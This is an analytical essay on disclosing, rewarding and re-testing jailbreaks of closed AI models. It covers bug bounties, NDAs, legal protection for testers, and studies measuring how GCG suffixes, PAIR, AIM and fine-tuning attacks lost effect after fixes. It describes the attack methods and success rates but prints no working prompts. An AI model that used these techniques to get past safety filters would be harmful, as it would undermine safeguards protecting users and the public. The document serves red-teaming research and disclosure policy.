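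This uncertainty matters to anyone who published a session before August. The blog post advises them to treat any secret that an agent handled in a shared session as stolen, which means replacing passwords and keys. With a dated notice from each company, they would have known which sessions were at risk.

Account sanctions can now also affect evidence. Anthropic warns in its documentation that newer models may ignore a block if the account that produced it is "no longer in good standing". If Anthropic suspended a researcher's account, colleagues might be unable to replay the blocks the researcher had saved.

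### Why the response may have changed

The simplest explanation is that the second report showed real harm. Green had shown that a block could be moved between accounts, but said he couldn't do much with it. Panfilov and colleagues could read the blocks' contents, had found strangers' passwords, and estimated that decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning through Haiku would cost about $720. In August, Green credited them with "a real working attack".

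The companies' speed is some evidence that the flaw was critical, but the blog post treats it as proof. A company may also act quickly because a fix is easy or because publication is near. Speed also doesn't show which harm the companies cared about. Anthropic's help page puts distillation first, so the threat to its own business may have mattered more to the company than the 182 credentials.

OpenAI's two responses may differ simply because the second team supplied full technical details, whereas OpenAI had rejected Green's report as impossible to reproduce. If OpenAI couldn't get Green's demonstration to work in May, it never judged how severe the problem was, so the later paper can't have changed that judgment. Google may not have changed its position at all, since it may have first heard of the problem through the July findings.

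Anthropic may also have been tightening these rules anyway. It had accused the three Chinese companies before the July tests. When the researchers ran their attack, Fable 5 already had the refusal label, and other Claude models already could not read its blocks. Anthropic could have planned the autumn changes as part of the same campaign against distillation and brought some of them forward. An API setting for the new conversation check has 1 August 2026 in its name, which suggests that work on it began before the paper came out. Without the date of the researchers' report, outsiders cannot tell whether that work began before Anthropic received the report.

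## Bug bounties and legal protection for outside testers

In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to cut off access for people who tried to read o1's hidden reasoning. Since March 2026, it has offered to pay some outsiders who succeed and report it, through a Safety Bug Bounty covering model outputs that "return proprietary information related to reasoning" (OpenAI, 2026). Testers who join a bounty programme get permission to test and perhaps a reward, but they usually have to keep the finding confidential until the developer agrees to release it. Working outside a programme leaves them freer to publish, but they may be breaking the developer's terms of service and have little legal protection.

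### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI (2023) left jailbreaks out of its first bounty programme, which opened in April 2023 and runs on Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for many developers. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules, under which problems with a model's answers earned nothing unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact". Ordinary security flaws earned $200 to $6,500 each, and a researcher could receive at most $20,000.

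OpenAI said that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them through a separate form. That is a fair description of the underlying weaknesses, such as the one that adversarial suffixes exploit, but a developer can often stop a particular attack quickly. For example, OpenAI's API was blocking Dropbox's two-token strings within five days of the report.

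Rewards for security flaws have since risen steeply. OpenAI raised its maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the path to AGI*). Critical flaws in ChatGPT, Codex or the API now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones earn up to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

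OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, is open to the public and covers some flaws in how AI products behave. It pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The main category is agents that an attacker can hijack through text the agents read, as Radware did with ShadowLeak before the programme existed. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to harm and the finder can propose "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

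OpenAI still mostly pays for problems it can fix one at a time. Weaknesses that closed models share with open ones often come from training, and those are the hardest to describe as individually fixable problems.

For hijacked agents, the attack must also work at least 50% of the time. This improves the evidence because a finder has to repeat the attack and count the successes. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, since an attacker who can send a thousand emails for almost nothing doesn't need each one to work.

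### Private bounties for biology

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in private programmes, where it chooses the testers. The best documented of these concern biology. Testers look for a single prompt that gets the model to answer a fixed set of dangerous questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The table draws on OpenAI's pages for the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and on the July 2026 announcement that made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026).

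| Testing period | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five biology questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6, then later models | A predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. If OpenAI accepts them, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

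OpenAI doubled the reward in July without reporting whether anyone had won it. A developer might raise a prize because nobody has claimed it, or because a winner has convinced the company that more testing is worthwhile. Even if OpenAI had reported the result, the rounds would be hard to compare, because a prompt that has to work on five questions is easier to find than one that has to work on ten, and a filter in Codex may differ from one in ChatGPT.

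### Anthropic's jailbreak tests

Anthropic has published more about what its testers found. In August 2024 it started an invitation-only programme with HackerOne, another bounty company, and offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. It used the programme to test Constitutional Classifiers, which filter inputs and outputs. These filters are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

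*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. To win, a tester had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, and nobody did. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, and a filter is easier to secure when it can overblock.

Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals of real users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, and let the public attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. After two days without a winner, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Four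 people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Participants therefore beat the practical version within a week, though only about 1% of them succeeded. Readers know this because Anthropic published how many people tried and for how long. If it had announced only that one universal jailbreak existed, readers couldn't have judged how hard it was to find. Anthropic described the winners' techniques in general terms, so publishing the numbers gave attackers little help.

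In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of its classifiers. The program was again open only by invitation. Shortly afterward, Anthropic used the classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4.

### Where Google draws the line

Under rules Google published in October 2023, a finder could earn a reward for extracting training data word for word if the text contained sensitive information, but not if it was public and harmless. A single attack could therefore produce some results that qualified and others that didn't. If the repeated-word attack had been on a Google model, the personal contact details it extracted would have qualified, but a chapter of Harry Potter would not have.

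In October 2025 Google opened a separate public bounty programme for AI products. It paid up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for flaws such as hidden text that makes an assistant act against its user. Google excluded jailbreaks and other content problems and asked people to report them through the feedback buttons in its products, partly because those reports include details such as the model version and the conversation. Later researchers need those details to judge an old result, but the feedback goes only to Google. Google lets finders publish in-scope flaws once it has had time to fix them.

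### A $2,000 award for a fine-tuning attack

OpenAI's security programme has paid a bounty for at least one attack on a model's safety training. The attack, described in *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan et al., 2025), lets customers fine-tune a model on harmless examples so that it answers harmful requests in a form that filters tend to miss.

The researchers used open-weight models to find out which defences would stop the attack. On Llama 3 8B, an earlier attack that also used only harmless examples succeeded on 73% of harmful requests with no added defence, and on 5% to 14% with any one of three defences. The new attack succeeded on 56% without a defence and on 47% to 65% with one. The researchers then ran their procedure through the companies' own fine-tuning services, where it succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o and 72% to Claude Haiku. The method transferred to these closed models,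 but only on the open models could the researchers switch each defence on and off to measure its effect.

The researchers told OpenAI about the vulnerability on 17 January 2025, filed a security report six days later and received $2,000 on 21 February. They told Anthropic on 5 February, and it acknowledged the problem on 18 February. Both companies endorsed statements that they understood the vulnerability and permitted publication.

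Neither the paper nor the researchers' web page, *Using Harmless Data to create Harmful AI*, describes a fix. According to the web page, an attacker could make such a model for under $100, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safeguards blocked the results "as of today". So both companies apparently let the researchers publish while the attack still worked, which was generous by the usual standards for software.

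OpenAI's published rules excluded jailbreaks, so it presumably treated this one as a flaw in its fine-tuning service. The payment makes the finding more credible, but OpenAI acknowledged only that there was a vulnerability. It did not confirm the 57% figure, although it had confirmed the hidden sizes in 2024.

### What confidentiality does to the record

Kazdan and colleagues could publish because two companies agreed, but OpenAI's programme did not guarantee permission. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that finders had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised its release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. TechTarget said the programme forbade public disclosure. The two descriptions may differ little in practice, because finders gained no right to publish when the 90 days ran out. Project Zero, by contrast, does not need the vendor's permission to publish.

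OpenAI has since used softer wording for security flaws. In its policy on CVE numbers, it promises to agree on a timeline with finders once a fix is ready, and to credit those who want it. But on its general disclosure page, OpenAI requires people who send encrypted reports to share the information "unconditionally". That seems to rule out reports sent on the condition that the finder can publish on a certain date.

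Confidentiality can speed up a repair because a finder can safely send a working attack, and the developer's engineers can reproduce it without racing against criminals. Pogorelec writes that OpenAI now pays more for reports with a reliable proof of concept because these help its engineers isolate the bug. OpenAI could not reproduce Green's report on encrypted reasoning, and a larger reward for complete evidence might have encouraged him to include his scripts.

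In May 2025, a researcher emailed OpenAI to report that its transcription model seemed to be leaking other people's conversations. The researcher had avoided Bugcrowd because of its confidentiality terms. After 47 days with only an automatic reply, the researcher published a warning without technical details. OpenAI responded the next day that overlong audio had reached the model as an empty request, so the model had made up the text, and that a fix was already in place. The researcher apologised for the false alarm, which would probably have stayed private if OpenAI had replied promptly.

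Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, objected to OpenAI's rule when the programme opened. She told TechTarget that "the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs" for pay that isn't guaranteed. She also argued that the public should hear about any flaw a company decides not to fix. OpenAI usually justifies silence by saying that users are at risk until a repair is ready, but that reason doesn't apply when no repair is coming, because silence then only keeps users from protecting themselves.

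When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it keeps the kind of discretion over disclosure that researchers give up when they sign its biology NDA. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it reserves the right to disclose these flaws when it judges this to be in the public interest. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it also generally stays out of other companies' bounty programmes.

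The case for secrecy is much stronger in biology than in ordinary software. Someone could misuse a working universal prompt the day it was published, and the model's answers might themselves be dangerous. This justifies withholding prompts and completions, perhaps for years. It is a weaker reason for keeping all findings and communications secret, which prevents a winner from revealing even that GPT-5 failed the test. Anthropic's figures from February 2025 show that a developer can publish the results of a test without publishing the prompts that worked.

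A broad NDA may also make it harder for testers to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. A tester bound to keep all findings confidential might need OpenAI's permission before telling Anthropic or Google. OpenAI could warn them itself, but if it did so privately, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Nondisclosure agreements also bias the public record. Anyone who counts published jailbreaks of GPT-5 will miss those found under an NDA. If OpenAI then fixes them, the model will look as though it never had those weaknesses.

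### Terms of service and US law

Outside a bounty programme, people who attack a model usually do so without permission. OpenAI's terms of use forbid bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorised jailbreaking of its products to get harmful output. Rules like these, read literally, cover most jailbreak research, including tests of whether an old jailbreak still works.

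The most likely penalty for outside testers is the loss of an account, which can end a study of a closed model. In January 2024 the researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published evidence that Midjourney, a closed image generator, would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney had banned Southen more than once while he was collecting the images.

Lawsuits and prosecutions are less likely but more serious. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers, and a company might argue that a tester who breaks its terms has no authorisation. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and because it concerns security flaws,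 it may not help someone who tests whether a chatbot shows racial bias or reproduces novels.

Copyright law raises a different problem, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption when, in the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for another to protect research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

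The Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian did not grant it. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that the obstacles the petitioners described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms, came from developers' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped developers from closing accounts.

The Office doubted that section 1201 covered much of this testing, and it did not rule that jailbreaking breaks copyright law. But its decision left researchers without an exemption to cite if a developer claims the section does apply. The next round should end in October 2027.

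### Promises not to punish testers

The obstacle is mostly the developers' own power to sue testers or suspend their accounts, so one remedy is for developers to promise not to use that power. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. A legal safe harbour would commit developers not to sue over good-faith testing that follows their disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts from suspension.

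Account protection is the harder promise to keep, because a developer's software receives only the prompts, and someone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested letting trusted bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Vouching would help independent testers less, and they have found many of the best-known jailbreaks. Anyone could appeal, but only after the suspension had stopped their test.

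Existing commitments are voluntary, and most have conditions. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI offers safe harbour to people who follow its bounty rules, but not to anyone who uses threats or extortion to force a response. A finder who announces a publication date in advance might reasonably worry that the company will treat it as a threat. Most AI companies' disclosure policies don't cover jailbreaks, so a promise limited to in-scope testing would leave most jailbreak research unprotected.

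In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which binds only the companies that adopt it. The safe harbour treats good-faith testing of AI systems as authorised, including tests for harmful behaviour that fall outside ordinary security testing.

### The EU's code of practice

The most detailed protection for outside testers is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. In its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their models after release. That access includes the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. A signatory does not have to provide access to a model that is at least as safe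 as one it has already assessed.

Signatories also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. This protection applies only if the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. Publishing on a timeline agreed in advance does not count as a threat, which removes the ambiguity in OpenAI's rule.

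The evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. It can take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. That limit is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days.

The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to report serious incidents. It does not require them to let any researcher who asks do the testing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act, and it can order access to a model for its own evaluation. Signing the code has legal value because companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but they may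 comply in another way.

The protection also covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its published criteria, which excludes a customer who stumbles on a jailbreak. It is less clear whether participants in OpenAI's biology bounty qualify. They apply, OpenAI vets them, and they test its most capable models, so they look much like external evaluators. If they qualify, OpenAI could not normally use its NDA to block their findings for more than 30 business days. It could invoke the exception for serious risks to keep a working prompt secret, but would find it harder to argue that publishing only the number of successful attempts increases the risk.

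## Re-testing attacks after a fix

Three studies from 2024 measured how well jailbreaks worked on OpenAI's models at different times or on successive versions. In each, older jailbreaks lost much of their effect, but the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. Government testers in Britain and the United States have since checked some fixes with much more access, but they could not confirm the final safeguards on one model because OpenAI had given them a misconfigured version.

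### The fall from 47% to 5%

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *JailbreakBench* so that other researchers could repeat jailbreak results. Earlier studies had often withheld their prompts or relied on APIs that kept changing, and some websites that collected jailbreaks had gone offline. The team set up a public archive of attack artefacts, which holds each attack's prompts, the model's replies, the settings and a verdict on whether each reply was harmful. They tried every attack on the same 100 harmful requests.

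One of the archived attacks is GCG, the search method behind the 2023 suffixes. The team used it to build a suffix on Vicuna for each of the 100 requests, then sent the suffixes unchanged to two closed models. The suffixes worked for 80 requests on Vicuna, 47 on GPT-3.5 and 4 on GPT-4.

In an appendix, Chao and colleagues add that the success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5% after they released the artefacts, "likely due to safety patches". GPT-4 was already at 4%, so the fall must have been on GPT-3.5. They give one date, 5 June 2024, but it could refer to either the first test or the re-test, so readers can't tell how long the suffixes kept working.

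The researchers had shared the exact strings with leading AI companies before publishing, so OpenAI probably had them. The researchers expected developers to train on the strings, but they cite no announcement of a fix and inferred the patch from the failed re-test.

The benchmark uses a dated snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, so OpenAI had not just pointed a general name at a newer model. In 2023 an OpenAI employee described the models in the API as static. If that was true of this snapshot, OpenAI probably blocked the suffixes with a filter around the model.

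The drop from 47% to 5% is far too large to be luck. The standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of a success rate *p* measured on *n* requests is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 100 requests, that is 5.0 percentage points for a rate of 47% and 2.2 points for a rate of 5%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 5.0² + 2.2², or 5.4 points, and the observed difference of 42 points is 7.7 times as large.

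This calculation treats the two tests as separate samples, although both used the same requests. Taking that into account gives the same answer. If exactly five requests succeeded in the re-test, at most five can have changed from failure to success, and if all five did, all 47 earlier successes had become failures. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a result this lopsided would be less than one in a billion. For GPT-4, by contrast, readers can learn almost nothing from the re-test, because the attack had barely worked to begin with.

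Other figures in the paper suggest that the change to GPT-3.5 may have affected more than meaningless suffixes. The archive also contains readable jailbreaks made with PAIR, which uses one language model to write prompts that attack another. Chao and colleagues sent these again with various defences added. One defence, a perplexity filter, blocks improbable text such as a GCG suffix but should let readable prompts through.

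| Target | PAIR prompts, no added defence | The same prompts with a perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 69% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 17% |

The researchers write that the filter was effective only against GCG, but the last row doesn't fit that claim. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had already changed GPT-3.5 by the time the researchers ran the second test. The prompts written for GPT-3.5 might also have been unusually fragile, working once but not reliably.

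### One name, two models

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also known as JailbreakRadar, comes closer to a continuous record. The researchers collected 17 jailbreak methods and 160 forbidden questions. Every two weeks, they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the methods that need no access to a model's weights.

On 16 February 2024, every attack on GPT-3.5 except PAIR began to weaken. Handwritten jailbreaks largely stopped working, as did most jailbreaks that disguise a question by encoding it or translating it into a rare language. PAIR and two other automated methods remained relatively effective.

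The researchers attribute the drop to an update that improved the model's safety training. According to a footnote, the name "GPT-3.5" pointed to a June 2023 snapshot before 16 February and to a January 2024 snapshot afterwards, so the researchers were testing two different models. The drop measures the difference between those models and is not evidence that OpenAI had patched the older one.

Results for AIM, a popular handwritten jailbreak, support this reading. In Chu and colleagues' main test, AIM worked on 99% of questions to GPT-3.5, presumably before the switch, and on 62% of questions to a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. In JailbreakBench, which used newer snapshots of both models, AIM worked on none of the 100 requests. Chao and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had patched it because it was so well known. If OpenAI had used a filter in front of all its models, AIM should also have stopped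 working on the old GPT-4 snapshot. But the fortnightly tests found only minor declines on that snapshot, and those were for other attacks. OpenAI probably trained its newer models to resist AIM and left the older ones unchanged.

GPT-4 also served as an accidental control. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which replies counted as successes, so a stricter judge could have produced a false drop. But a stricter judge should have lowered the scores for both models, and GPT-4's scores hardly changed.

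The GPT-3.5 results kept changing slightly after the switch. The researchers suspect that OpenAI was still updating the model. This is possible, but a model's replies are partly random, so some variation is normal even without updates.

### Old jailbreaks and new ones

In early 2024 customers could still use three 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 by their dated names. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, used them to compare old handwritten jailbreaks with an automated method that writes new prompts for each model. Takemoto tried 24 handwritten jailbreaks on each of 390 questions and counted a success if any worked. The automated method had up to 25 attempts.

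| Snapshot of GPT-3.5 | Old handwritten jailbreaks | Newly written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 77.2% | Over 80% |
| June 2023 | 66.1% | Over 80% |
| November 2023 | 51.3% | 81.0% |

GPT-3.5 was about as vulnerable to an attacker who could write new prompts in November 2023 as it had been in March. Someone who re-tested only the old jailbreaks would have concluded that it had become much safer.

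Many of the questions were mild, such as which stocks to buy. Without a jailbreak, the November snapshot answered 34.4% of all the questions when asked up to 25 times. The old jailbreaks raised that rate by only 17 percentage points, while the new prompts raised it by 47. The contrast is clearer for questions about illegal activity. The model answered none of these without a jailbreak, 10% with the old jailbreaks and 60% with the new prompts.

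On GPT-4, the old jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain questions did (35.4% compared with 46.9%). Takemoto suggests this is because people had written many of them for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may also have detected the jailbreaks and refused questions it would otherwise have answered. In either case, a low success rate for an old jailbreak doesn't show that the model refuses the underlying request.

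These results compare successive models, not one model before and after a patch, so they can't show what OpenAI did to any particular snapshot. But they are good evidence that a developer can make known prompts much less effective without doing much about new ones.

### Telling the causes apart

An old attack may appear to have stopped working on a closed model for several reasons. The developer may have retrained the model under the same name, added a filter that catches this type of attack, or blocked only the published strings. The model may also be just as vulnerable as before, while the judge that scores its responses has become stricter.

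The choice of judge can greatly change a result. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The phrase search from the 2023 suffix study agreed with the experts only 56.0% of the time, and it labelled 64.2% of the harmless examples as successful jailbreaks. Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. The team chose Llama 3 partly because it is an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4. An open judge lets later researchers score new replies the same way, so a stricter judge probably doesn't explain the fall from 47% to 5%.

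A better re-test would have three parts. The researcher would send the old strings to the closed model again, and would also send it new strings that the developer has never seen, made by the same method. As a control, the researcher would send the old strings to the open model on which they were built. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Old strings, closed model | Fresh strings, closed model | Old strings, open model |
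|---|---|---|---|
| The developer blocked the published strings | Fail | Work | Work |
| The developer added a filter for this type of attack | Fail | Fail | Work |
| The developer retrained the model | Fail | Fail or work less often | Work |
| The judge became stricter | Seem to fail | Seem to fail | Seem to fail |

If the old strings now seem to fail on the open model too, the problem lies with the judge or the researcher's set-up. The researcher should also send the closed model the same requests without the strings, because some apparent successes may be requests that the model would have answered anyway.

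Because GCG suffixes vary in strength from one search to the next, the researcher should first check that the fresh ones work on the open model. The sample also has to be large enough. With 100 requests in each set, a test would probably detect a fall from 47% to 30% but could easily miss a fall to 40%.

These tests don't distinguish a general filter from retraining, since either can stop both old and new strings. A distinct error message would point to a filter, as would unchanged log probabilities on harmless prompts, if the API returns them. Training a model only on the published strings might also look the same as blocking those strings.

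In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues report the fall only for the old strings. The closest thing to a test with new strings is a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, whose improved version of GCG reached 86% on GPT-3.5. They used different requests, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 5%, but it is so high that OpenAI probably didn't remove the underlying weakness.

### What a failed re-test does to the original claim

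The JailbreakBench result describes one system at one time. If the same attack strings fail later, that is only weak evidence against the result, because the developer had the strings and a reason to block them.

A failed re-test is only weak evidence that the original report was wrong, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a reported attack on a closed model was genuine, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer has since stopped it if it was. If the report was wrong, the re-test is certain to fail. After a failed re-test, the reader's confidence should drop only from 90% to about 88%.

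If the report concerned an open-weight model, a genuine attack might have a 2% chance of failing when someone repeats it properly, so the same failure should reduce the reader's confidence from 90% to about 15%. Failed replications can therefore expose mistakes in research on open models, but they rarely can on closed ones. This protects honest researchers from unfair doubt, but it also protects careless ones, because a failed replication looks the same whether the original result was wrong or the developer has patched the attack.

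A failed re-test doesn't show that the weakness is gone, either. Takemoto's new prompts worked on a model that resisted many old ones, and Dropbox soon got past OpenAI's filter for repeated words. A successful re-test is much more informative, because it supports the original report and shows that the attack still works.

Rando and colleagues argue that silent updates spoil individual replications and may also leave the field unable to tell whether it is making progress. Researchers can't compare defences fairly if the target changes between tests.

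One could argue that old results matter less once users are protected. Rando and colleagues discuss a version of this argument, that layers of complex and partly secret defences may reduce failures enough even if nobody can prove that a system is safe. They accept that users benefit, but warn that keeping researchers from analysing other kinds of systems has led to serious security breaches.

The reply is strongest when researchers report an attack mainly to get it fixed. Rando and colleagues distinguish research on real security flaws from research meant to advance scientific understanding. A report of a security flaw succeeds if it leads the developer to stop the attack, even if nobody can repeat the test. But for researchers who want to learn why attacks transfer or which defences work, losing the original system is a serious setback.

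The reply also assumes that outsiders know users are protected. Outsiders can check this only with new attacks, and they need the old success rate to judge how much the protection has improved. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but point out that most can still produce harmful text under a strong enough attack. Re-testing old strings may show progress against common attacks, but it can't measure how well a model resists the best new one.

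### Re-tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test fixes under better conditions because developers give them access before a model's release and sometimes show them how its safeguards work internally. Both bodies can then try a new attack on each version of a defence.

In 2025, US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models' release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CyberScoop reports that one jailbreak was so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of trying to patch the flaw. An outsider who saw only that the jailbreak had stopped working could have mistaken the new architecture for a block on one prompt.

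OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes similar work the institutes did for the company. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. In certain conditions, the flaws could let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

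NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements at both companies. This is better evidence than a failed re-test by an outsider, because the testers and the developers agree that there were flaws and that the developers responded. But their agreement doesn't establish how well each fix works against variants of the original attack.

The record for GPT-5.5 is less complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests in six hours. The jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Digital Watch's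 *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI gave the same account.

The card also describes separate tests by other outside experts. OpenAI writes that its final safeguards blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak it had verified from those tests. That claim doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI may well have stopped that one too, but the card reports no independent check that it did.

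OpenAI's next round of testing shows why the choice of attack matters in a re-test. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks and measured the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0%. OpenAI then added further defences and ran the same attack again, and the figure fell to zero.

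UK AISI tried to find new attacks instead. By the time the card came out, it had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate these jailbreaks, but that UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's figure of zero is compatible with UK AISI's success because OpenAI was re-testing an attack it already knew.

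OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. By that standard, the time a skilled tester needs to find a new one is a better measure than whether a known attack still works. UK AISI's testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the policy's exact wording, the reasoning of the model that checks for dangerous content, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, so real attackers would probably need longer. But finding one "within hours" for GPT-5.6 doesn't suggest a large improvement on the six hours for GPT-5.5.

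The same access also lets these testers explain a failed attack much better than outsiders can. They can see the label when a classifier flags a prompt. If no classifier flags it and the model still refuses, the refusal more likely comes from the model's training. An outsider usually sees only a refusal in both cases.

However, much of what the public knows about these tests comes from the developers. In its account of the UK AISI rounds, OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or jailbreaks, or any success rates. UK AISI says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. But an institute can help a company fix a flaw without publishing enough for anyone else to check the fix.

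### Keeping a better record

Researchers can improve part of the record without the developers' help by keeping dated copies of their prompts and the models' replies. JailbreakBench's public leaderboard now automatically dates each test, which would have removed the confusion over 5 June. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, researchers can deposit the files with a trusted institution and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from them. Anyone who later sees the files can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered them. The hash proves that the files existed when it was published, but not that the closed model wrote the replies.

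Researchers could also keep some of their strings private. Chao and colleagues shared their artefacts with companies and then published them, so a developer could block or train on every string. If they had withheld a random half, they could have compared the two halves after the success rate fell. A drop only in the published half would have pointed to a block on those strings, and a drop in both to a broader change. Withholding strings gives the developer fewer examples to learn from, so researchers should still describe the method in full and hold back only as many strings as the comparison needs.

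Change notices would help most for the least effort. OpenAI could have settled the main question about the JailbreakBench result with one sentence saying when it made the change and whether it had changed the model or a filter. To keep the work manageable, developers could limit notices to changes they make in response to a published attack.

Preserved snapshots make comparisons like Takemoto's possible, but they take computing power to run and keep their old weaknesses, as AIM's success on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shows. Customers may also go on using them. If the developer protects those customers by putting a new filter in front of a snapshot, researchers lose the system they wanted to preserve. The fall in JailbreakBench happened under a dated name, so a snapshot's name alone can't guarantee that the whole system has stayed the same. Developers could give the filters version numbers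 too, and return them with each reply.

Escrowed access would avoid some of these problems. The developer, or an institution it trusts, would keep the old model together with its filters and settings, and let approved researchers test it through a controlled interface. Ordinary customers would use the patched system, so preserving the old one would not leave them exposed. The work with UK AISI shows that developers can give outsiders this kind of access, at least before release. Preserving every model this way would be expensive, so it makes most sense for results that courts or regulators rely on.

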